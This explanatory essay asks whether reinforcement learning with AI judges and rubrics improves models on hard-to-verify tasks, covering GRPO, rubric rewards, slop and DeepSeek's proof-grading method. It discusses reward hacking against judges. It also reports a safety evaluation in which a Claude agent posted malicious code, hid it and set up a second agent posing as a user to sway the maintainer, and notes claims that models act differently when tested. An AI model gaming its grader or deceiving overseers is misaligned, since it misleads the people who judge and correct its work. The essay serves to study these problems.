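# Whether reinforcement learning from AI judges works for tasks that are hard to verify

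## How a judge replaces an answer key, and what "generalise" means here

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. With large language models, the method has produced its largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the result can serve as the reward. Most of what people want from a language model, such as an essay or advice to a patient, can't be checked this way, so developers increasingly have a second language model grade the first, often against a written list of criteria. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the trained model better at the task or only better at getting high scores from its grader. The reward would rise in either case, so it can't show which has happened.

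### Learning from the group average

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training changes those probabilities. Researchers call the model under training the policy. A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt: 64 of them in DeepSeekMath, and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek widely known. Each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

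$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" of answer $i$. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that answer and a negative one lowers it, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. The algorithm also limits how much one round of updates can change the probabilities, and penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

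GRPO compares answers only with one another, not with a fixed standard, so it reinforces a mediocre answer if the rest of the group is worse. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a weakness that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes. The arithmetic doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, though.

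### Checkers, reward models and judges

The most dependable source of reward is a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is right. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For competition programming, DeepSeek compiled the code and ran it against prepared test cases. The reward is usually 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026). Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correctness and formatting, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

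DeepSeek deliberately kept learned graders out of this training because, in its experience, they are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, the policy raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure.

A reward model can score answers on tasks that no checker can handle. Cameron Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the standard way to build one. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, over many such pairs, and a model is trained on those choices to give any answer a single score. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 instead of people to compare the answers. It ran each comparison four times with the two answers in random order, averaged the verdicts, and kept only pairs with a clear winner, 66,000 in all. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable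 in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

That precaution addresses a common complaint that reward models overfit to superficial features. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among these features. A single score also comes without reasons, so a developer cannot easily tell whether it reflects accuracy or polish. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

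A judge is a language model instructed to grade answers, and it can be an off-the-shelf model. Wolfe describes judges that pick the better of two answers, judges that rate one answer on a scale, and judges that are given a reference answer. Judges have known biases: they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and the order of presentation can sway them. They also struggle to grade answers to problems they cannot solve.

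A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that limits the judge's discretion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing and sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict. With an analytic rubric, it gives a score for each of several dimensions. Atomic rubrics break quality into small statements that are each true or false of the answer.

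Experts can write these statements, as physicians did for the rubrics of HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations. Training requires rubrics for far more prompts than most experts have time to cover, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The models worked from reference answers, which supplied the expert knowledge. Without a good reference answer, the rubric is limited to knowledge the model writing it already has.

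Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of this scheme, in which the rubric has one criterion, correctness, and a program checks it. Replacing the answer key with a judge therefore hardly changes the form of the reward, but it makes the verdict less reliable. The judge gives an opinion on whether an answer "explains the risks clearly", while a program that compares two numbers gives the same result every time.

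### From verdicts to reward: an example

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that turns a judge's verdicts into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds of the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is

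$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is therefore the total weight of the merits an answer shows and the faults it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria so that it stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose somebody asks how to treat a small burn at home. The rubric gives weight 5 to advice to cool the burn under running water, weight 3 to an explanation of when to see a doctor, and weight −2 to the fault of recommending butter. Answer A mentions the water, leaves out the doctor and does not recommend butter. It scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Three other answers to the same question complete the group:

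| Answer | Water (5) | Doctor (3) | No butter (2) | Reward | Minus the mean (0.6) | Divided by the standard deviation (0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

The update makes A and B more likely, and pushes B four times as hard as A. It makes C slightly less likely and D much less likely. A gains even though it never mentions a doctor, because the group's average reward is low. If the other three answers had all scored 1.0, the mean would have been 0.925 and A would have become less likely. The butter criterion has no effect here because all four answers avoid the fault. Each earns 0.2 for that, as a blank page would, and the 0.2 cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

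Some researchers skip the last column, where the differences are divided by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that uses the raw differences instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the reason with a group of eight answers that a checker has split seven to one. The standard deviation of this group is small, so dividing by it multiplies the differences by about three, compared with two for an evenly split group. The division therefore gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and less weight to prompts with more evenly mixed results.

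In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric in a single call and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if every part is. Criteria that describe faults can be confusing, because "true" then means that the answer is bad, and the judge's instructions include several examples of this. The training data in these experiments contain only positive weights. Gunjal and colleagues likewise phrase their pitfalls positively, for instance by stating that the response avoids misinformation. They also tried having the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to weigh the criteria and makes that weighing harder to inspect.

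A judge's mistakes directly affect training. If the judge wrongly credits answer A with explaining when to see a doctor, A's reward rises to 1.0, the group's mean rises to 0.675, and A's difference from the mean rises from +0.1 to +0.325. Training now reinforces the incomplete answer as strongly as the complete one. Scattered mistakes like this should largely average out over thousands of prompts. But if the judge wrongly gives credit whenever an answer has a particular feature, the mistakes will not average out, and the policy will learn to produce that feature.

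Some judges err much more often than others. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on each criterion with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of verdicts in medicine and 75.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B reached about 92% in both. Training against the weaker judge produced large gains in reward, but these mostly disappeared when the three frontier models did the grading.

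### Hard-to-verify tasks and slop

A task is hard to verify when there is no easy, reliable way to check the answer. The task may still have right and wrong answers. Medical advice, for example, can be plainly wrong even though no program can reliably detect the error. Preparation can make checking easier. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the programming site LeetCode as an example, and contrasts it with a request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players helps but leaves some checking to do. Instructions with many requirements are also awkward to check because, as *Soft-SVeRL* notes, a response may satisfy only some of them, and a single right-or-wrong verdict cannot express that.

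Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so this is more a rule of thumb than a law, but it matches the record so far. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument based on how far a model can practise a task. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he says the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for them. Essay writing easily meets the first two requirements but lacks the reward, because writing is "extremely unverifiable", as Kian Kyars puts it in *What is RLVR?*. Judge-based training tries to supply that reward.

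When models do such tasks badly, they often produce slop, which is text or code that looks competent but is of low quality. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) give the most careful definition for text in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define the word, and sorted the replies into seven codes under three themes. The examples below paraphrase their guide for annotators.

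| Theme | Code | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little content | A long sentence about the modern world and its many factors that never names a topic |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not serve the request | Health benefits of running, in reply to a question about a faster marathon |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or invented claims | Research credited to a Harvard professor who does not exist |
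| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one | A claim that a year's economic policies benefited everyone |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | Three sentences in a row that each announce the same success |
| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences that do not build on one another | Polar bears, ice cream and winter sports in one paragraph on climate |
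| Style quality | Tone | Wordy, stilted or needlessly complex language, or the wrong register | A personal travel blog in the language of an official brochure |

The definition does not turn on who wrote the text. People write slop too, and not all AI text qualifies.

Three professional copy editors then applied the codes to news articles and short answers to search queries. They often marked the same passages. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks worse when one label is uncommon, and a second measure that allows for this was somewhat higher, at 0.07 to 0.21.

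The detailed results make it harder to turn the list into a rubric. All seven codes helped to predict whether an editor would call a text slop, and relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors. On that second measure, the editors agreed well about factual errors (0.75), but relevance and tone were among the codes they agreed on least (0.24 each).

### What "does it generalise?" can mean

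People who ask whether reinforcement learning "generalises" beyond mathematics and code may be asking any of three questions, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the others.

One sense of "generalise" is that the method works when a developer applies it directly to a new domain. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical prompts with medical rubrics and then tested it on medical conversations. A gain on that test shows that the method can work in medicine, but not whether the model also improved at law. A developer who wants a better legal model may have to write legal rubrics and train again. The test also needs a measure of quality other than the judge that supplied the reward, because that judge will give high scores to a policy that has learned to exploit it.

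Another question is whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check, which researchers call transfer. If it carried over fully, training would not need judges, because a model could become a better essayist by practising mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a discouraging case, since DeepSeek reported limited performance in writing after training it on reasoning tasks alone. But results from a single model are not enough to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes experiments that vary the two independently. In these experiments, open-ended quality stayed low when a checker provided the reward, whatever the source of the prompts.

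Developers can train a judge or reward model on problems with known answers. DeepSeek did this for *DeepSeekMath*, using a rule about correctness to label the reward model's training data. In mathematics, developers can check such a grader against the answer key. It is much harder to establish whether it would also grade an essay or a research plan well, because these have no answer key and developers have to rely on human opinion instead.

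Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, a general model rather than a specially trained judge, the same guide that the editors had used. It labelled 8% of the texts as slop, where the editors labelled about a third, so it clearly applied the label too rarely. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.01. But the editors' kappas with one another were hardly better, and a low score doesn't count for much against a judge unless people agree on the labels.

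## Three answers to the question

Researchers and commentators give three broad answers to whether an AI judge can replace an answer key. Optimists expect a good enough judge to do for essays and research roughly what checkers did for mathematics. Others expect real but smaller gains. Sceptics think that a policy trained against a judge mainly learns to score well with it, not to do the task better. Few people hold any of these positions in pure form, and they disagree partly about how long the gains last.

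### A good enough judge will do

The optimistic case rests on the idea that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Many readers can tell a clear argument from a muddled one without being able to write the clear one. A writer can continue from each sentence in thousands of ways, most of which lead to a mediocre page, and has nothing to show which few lead to a good one. A reader comparing two finished pages only has to decide which is better. Under GRPO, the judge doesn't have to measure an essay's absolute quality accurately, as long as it gives the better essay the higher score.

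Some invented numbers show how far this could go. Suppose a policy gives a good answer one time in ten. In a group of 16 answers, the chance that at least one is good is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, so most groups contain an answer worth rewarding. Suppose also that a mediocre judge approves 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 80 good ones and 180 bad ones, so good answers make up 31% of the approved answers, compared with 10% of the original ones. If training makes the policy's next answers resemble the approved ones, the same judge, with the same error rate, raises the share of good answers to 64% in a second round and 88% in a third.

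This result requires a policy that already produces good answers occasionally, because the judge can only reward answers the policy produces. It also requires a judge whose mistakes don't favour any particular kind of bad answer.

Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the advantage of judging an answer over producing one, and some have tried to measure it. Optimists add that the gap doesn't have to close as policies improve, because judges are language models too, and each generation can supply the judges for the next. Developers can also give the judge help that the policy lacks, such as a reference answer or more time to think.

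Jason Weston, a researcher at Meta, has put the optimistic view most boldly. "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", he posted in September 2026, as Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports. The human evidence for this was 38 judgements. Weston claims that developers can build a judge that is good enough, not that any judge will do. The ordinary judges that Meta tried usually preferred AI-written sections of research papers to the experts' originals. Meta's report on the work, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), offers the method as a template for other tasks without a checker. Developers take work by human experts as the standard and have a model learn criteria that separate the experts' work from that of the policy, the model being trained. They revise the criteria as the policy improves, until no gap remains between the two. The Meta team used mid-sized models and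 expects frontier models to do better in both roles. It also concedes that its criteria may still be biased towards its own model and don't yet fully capture expert quality.

The argument from recognition fails for faults that are easy to make and hard to see. A policy needs no skill to put a wrong sign in the fortieth line of a proof, or to give ten times the right dose in an otherwise sensible answer about a medicine. The reader then has to do the searching, because the fault could be in any line. An invented citation takes a second to write and perhaps ten minutes to expose. A bad design in code may do no harm until somebody tries to change the program a year later, so a judge has to imagine that attempt.

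Recognizing good work also gets harder as the work gets better. People, like AI judges, struggle to grade answers to problems they cannot solve. Human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods that rely less and less on people. An optimist can supply that help, for instance by having one model look up every citation while another reworks the calculations. These checks replace part of the judge's opinion and work best for factual errors. They help less when every sentence in an essay is true but the argument is weak.

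### Real gains, but smaller ones

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same curve, and that the curve has not yet bent. They include capabilities that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The more cautious camp disputes this claim.

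Favaro and Clark's evidence comes mostly from inside Anthropic. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up from roughly 26% six months earlier. Their evidence on code quality is staff opinion, which was not unanimous. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. They also tested research judgement on 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step proposed by the best November 2025 model in 51% of comparisons, and the step proposed by the best April 2026 model in 64%. Favaro and Clark suggest that models may lack "research taste" for a time and then acquire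 it, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

These figures support judges less than they seem to, because judges produced two of them. A Claude model also decided which programming sessions had succeeded. Anthropic checked the research comparison using 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that check, so the judge was not simply favouring suggestions from models. However, the judge had hindsight, which makes a good suggestion much easier to recognise, and a judge of a new research plan would not have it.

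The philosopher Toby Ord disputed Anthropic's picture in the same month. He doesn't expect all abilities to rise together, and thinks that performance on unverifiable tasks will level off at a lower point than performance on verifiable ones. A shared curve so far doesn't count for much against this, because growth towards a low ceiling and growth towards a high one look alike at the start. The standard S-curve has the formula

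$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the time at which the curve is halfway up. Long before $t_0$ the curve is very close to $L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$, which doubles at a steady pace that depends only on $k$. Halving the ceiling leaves that pace unchanged. Favaro and Clark themselves mention that their exponential trends could turn out to be S-curves, and that the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data. They just think a stall unlikely.

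Reinforcement learning of every kind gives a model little information for the amount of text it writes, which is one reason to expect limits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pre-training, the model gets a token's worth of information for every token it produces. In training with a checker, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit marking the answer right or wrong. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, the verdict is so predictable that it carries about 0.08 bits on average. A judge with ten true-or-false criteria can return up to ten bits per answer, but that is still very little for a long answer, and some of the bits will be wrong.

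Because the policy learns so little from each attempt, it needs a great many of them. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, uses this point in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) to explain why models have been slow to learn to use a computer the way a person does, by clicking through websites and applications. The results are easy to verify, for example by checking whether an item was ordered. But a thousand copies of a model can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. In programming, by contrast, a developer can give a thousand copies the same project in identical containers and let each try to add the same missing feature. Patel calls this suitability for mass practice "grindability" and considers it as important as verifiability.

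His argument divides hard-to-verify tasks in a way that matters for judges:

| Task | Can a program check the result? | Can a policy repeat it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature to a program | Yes, as far as the tests go | Yes |
| Order an item from a website | Yes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Write an essay | No | Yes |
| Build a business | In part, after months or years | No |

A policy can write a thousand essays on one prompt in an afternoon, so training it only requires a reward, which a judge can supply. A business, by contrast, needs customers, and nobody can restart the market to see whether a different first decision would have worked better. Patel gives court cases and elections as further examples. A judge could predict how a business plan would fare, but the policy would then be training on forecasts whose accuracy could take years to check.

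Patel thinks that better programming models may solve the computer-use problem by building faithful copies of websites and applications. He is less sure about the AI companies' larger bet that practice on enough checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver that can also handle business and politics, which he calls an open empirical question. His one piece of evidence against it is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when people use them on longer inputs than they were trained on. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to running a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Handling a longer input is also a different problem from learning a new trade.

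Patel thinks progress will continue past that point, with models learning from the work they do for customers. In his sketch of how this might look by the end of 2027, a model works alongside somebody for a week. If the person gives a thumbs up, training transfers what the model learned that week into its permanent weights. One technique for this, on-policy self-distillation, trains the model to make the same predictions without the week's record as it makes with the whole record in its context. The technique doesn't need a checker, but the thumbs up is itself a judgement, and a busy customer may be easier to fool than a careful judge with a rubric.

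Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. Most such measurements use tasks on which success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. But when they had frontier models carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. The gap can widen while AI gets better at both kinds of task, as long as it improves faster on the verifiable ones, so their observation is compatible with Ord's lower plateau but also with a long delay and no plateau.

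### Learning to please the judge

The sceptics' argument predates the current methods. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy described the reward models then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as "just a vibe check". He argued that they give high scores to the kind of answer people tend to like, which is only a proxy for solving the user's problem. Developers could not run RLHF for long, because the policy soon learned to exploit the reward model. Karpathy thought nobody had yet shown convincing reinforcement learning at scale in an open domain, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for a summary or a joke.

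Some of Karpathy's argument is out of date. Another of his hard cases was rewriting Java code in Python, and a good test suite can now supply much of the reward for that task. Judges with rubrics are also more specific than the reward models he had in mind. But his main objection applies to any grader whose score can differ from the quality it is meant to measure, and Yang and colleagues describe the scores of today's judges as proxies too.

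A small change to the earlier example shows why sceptics aren't reassured by a judge that is right most of the time. Suppose again that one answer in ten is good, but that another one in ten is faulty and polished. The remaining eight are plainly bad. The judge approves 80% of the good answers and 20% of the plainly bad ones, as before. It misses the faults in the polished answers and likes the polish, so it approves 90% of those. In each round, the policy's next answers again take on the mix of the approved ones:

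| Rounds of training | Good | Faulty but polished | Plainly bad | Answers the judge approves | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 48% | 54% | 61% |
| 2 | 36% | 46% | 18% | 74% | 48% |
| 3 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 83% | 41% |
| 4 | 38% | 61% | 1% | 85% | 37% |
| 10 | 24% | 76% | 0% | 88% | 26% |

The share of good answers almost quadruples in three rounds, then falls as polished but flawed answers replace good ones. The judge's approval keeps rising throughout. The judge doesn't change, but the accuracy of its verdicts drops from 73% to 26% because training produces more and more of the kind of answers it misjudges.

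The first rows support the optimists' view. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have a better model than at the start, which fits DeepSeek's decision to use preference rewards only briefly, at the end of training. Real training is more complicated, and a developer can replace or repair the judge during it, as Meta's method does. Sceptics reply that a stronger policy will find the next weakness too. Yang and colleagues describe a version of this danger in systems where the policy, the judge and the practice tasks develop together. These can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines.

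Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, gave a version of the warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, consider RLHF a temporary fix because it gives a model an incentive to score highly and does not teach it to help people. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. In Field's account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task and ran into the project's maintainer. It hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the change was reasonable. The maintainer was in the position of a judge, and the agent tried to change the maintainer's opinion without fixing the code. The story illustrates the worry well, but it doesn't show that training against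 a judge caused the behaviour.

In another of the lectures, Christiano said that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Such a model could look better to a judge than to its users even if the judge made no mistakes about the answers it saw.

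Christiano was discussing the risk that AI systems escape human control. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to an interview from the same month, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, so it would be wrong to cite him as saying that judges are useless. He doubts that these improvements will be enough for superintelligence, and gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping it under control. A company that wants better legal memos next year could accept all of this and still train a model against a judge.

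### Where the views part

Mathematical proofs are the optimists' best example. A judge has to read any proof that isn't written in a formal language a program can check, so training on such proofs does depend on a judge. But mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, and a single false step makes it invalid. If judges do well on proofs because the standard is so clear, their success is weak evidence that they would do well on essays, where the standard is less clear. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, for example, copy editors could hardly agree on which texts were slop.

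The views also differ on how much skill carries over from checkable tasks. If much does, the bet Patel describes would succeed, and Ord's lower plateau would be hard to explain. If little does, each open-ended field needs its own reward, and success depends mainly on the quality of the judges.

Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about whether judges stay reliable when policies are trained against them. Measuring a judge's agreement with experts on a fixed set of answers can't settle this, as the falling accuracy in the table shows. For a useful experiment, researchers have to train a policy against the judge for a long time and then measure the policy's work in some other way. Sceptics predict that the judge's scores will increasingly diverge from this other measure as training goes on. Optimists expect the two to stay close if the judge is strong or developers keep repairing it.

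A judge can't penalise slop it doesn't recognise. Meta's approach uses published expert writing as the standard instead of asking people for labels, on which they disagree. But expert texts differ from model texts in many ways unrelated to quality, so a judge could learn to tell whether an expert or a model wrote a passage without learning to tell which passage is better.

The last dispute is about how much work experts have to do. Physicians can write criteria for a few thousand medical conversations, but not for everything a patient might ask, and a rubric written for current models may miss the faults of later ones. Meta's method relies on texts that experts have already written, which are plentiful for research papers and encyclopedia articles but much scarcer for confidential work such as legal advice or business strategy. If a judge needs fresh help from experts in every field and for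 every new generation of models, judge-based training can still work, but its progress will depend on how fast those experts work and how much they charge.

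## Mathematical proofs: where judge-based training has worked best

A program can't grade a written proof by comparing it with a correct one, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. Many problems ask only for a proof and have no final answer to check. When there is a final answer, a model can still reach it by faulty reasoning, so the grader has to read the argument.

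In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training a language model to read and grade proofs and using its grades as the reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that models trained on final answers were poor judges of proofs and often passed work with obvious logical flaws. Grades from such a judge can't improve a policy much, so the researchers trained the judge first.

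### Training the judge

The team collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. A second model then learned to write a critique of each proof and end it with a grade. Its reward was

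$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the expert's grade, $s'$ is the judge's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert failed earns half the reward.

This reward has a loophole. A judge can complain about an imaginary error in line 3, miss the real one in line 12, and still earn full marks for the correct grade. So experts also graded a set of critiques, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade, and the team trained another model to do the same. Shao and colleagues call it a meta-verifier. Its score for a critique, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a further factor in the judge's reward:

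$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The reward terms are multiplied together, so a critique that rests on invented faults receives little or no reward, even if its grade is accurate. The average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality was also used to reward the judge, so the increase doesn't rule out that the judge only learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly.

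### A proof writer that grades itself

With the judge in place, the team trained a policy to write proofs. They found that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the judge easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

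In this formula $s$ is the judge's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the policy gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the policy's self-critique. If $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1 throughout, the rewards are:

| Judge's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that can't solve the problem gets the most reward by grading its own proof 0. Suppose the proof is either right or worthless, with probability $p$ of being right. A self-grade of 1 then adds $0.24p$ to the reward on average, and a self-grade of 0 adds $0.24(1-p)$, so a 1 adds more only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. The policy can most reliably increase its reward by finding and fixing the proof's faults before submitting it.

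### Keeping the judge ahead of the policy

As a policy improves, its mistakes get subtler, and a judge trained on the old mistakes begins to miss them. The remedy is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest proofs, but somebody has to grade those first. At the start human graders did this with the judge's critiques to help them. Later Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The judge writes many independent critiques of each new proof.
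2. The meta-verifier examines every critique that reports a fault, several times over, and the critique counts only if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. The proof gets the lowest grade any critique gave it, provided enough of the critiques giving that grade are confirmed. If no critique found a real fault, it gets 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders altogether. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

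The procedure spends more computing power on judging than on writing any single proof. This can work because repeated readings can catch flaws that one reading would probably miss. If the judge notices a certain flaw in only one reading out of ten, the chance that it misses the flaw in 64 independent readings is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. More readings don't help if the judge can't recognize that kind of flaw.

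For the hardest problems, the finished model used a similar search. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 critiques. Mathematicians then graded the top-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is gold-medal standard, and also reached gold level on China's 2024 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

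These grades are good evidence against the strongest sceptical view, because human experts found that the proofs the judge passed were correct even after the policy had trained against the judge for several rounds. However, the evidence comes from only 24 contest problems, DeepSeek organised the grading, and the scores reflect both training and a compute-heavy search. In a separate comparison without the search, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts at 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own judge marked the work.

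### Mathematics since then

AI systems have moved beyond olympiad problems to research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems, each with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the computing cost at about $2,000. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

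A checker verified the Riemann proof and Astra's ten solutions, so they aren't evidence that judges work, even if judges helped train the models. Many of OpenAI's October papers were not verified this way. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

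### Partial credit

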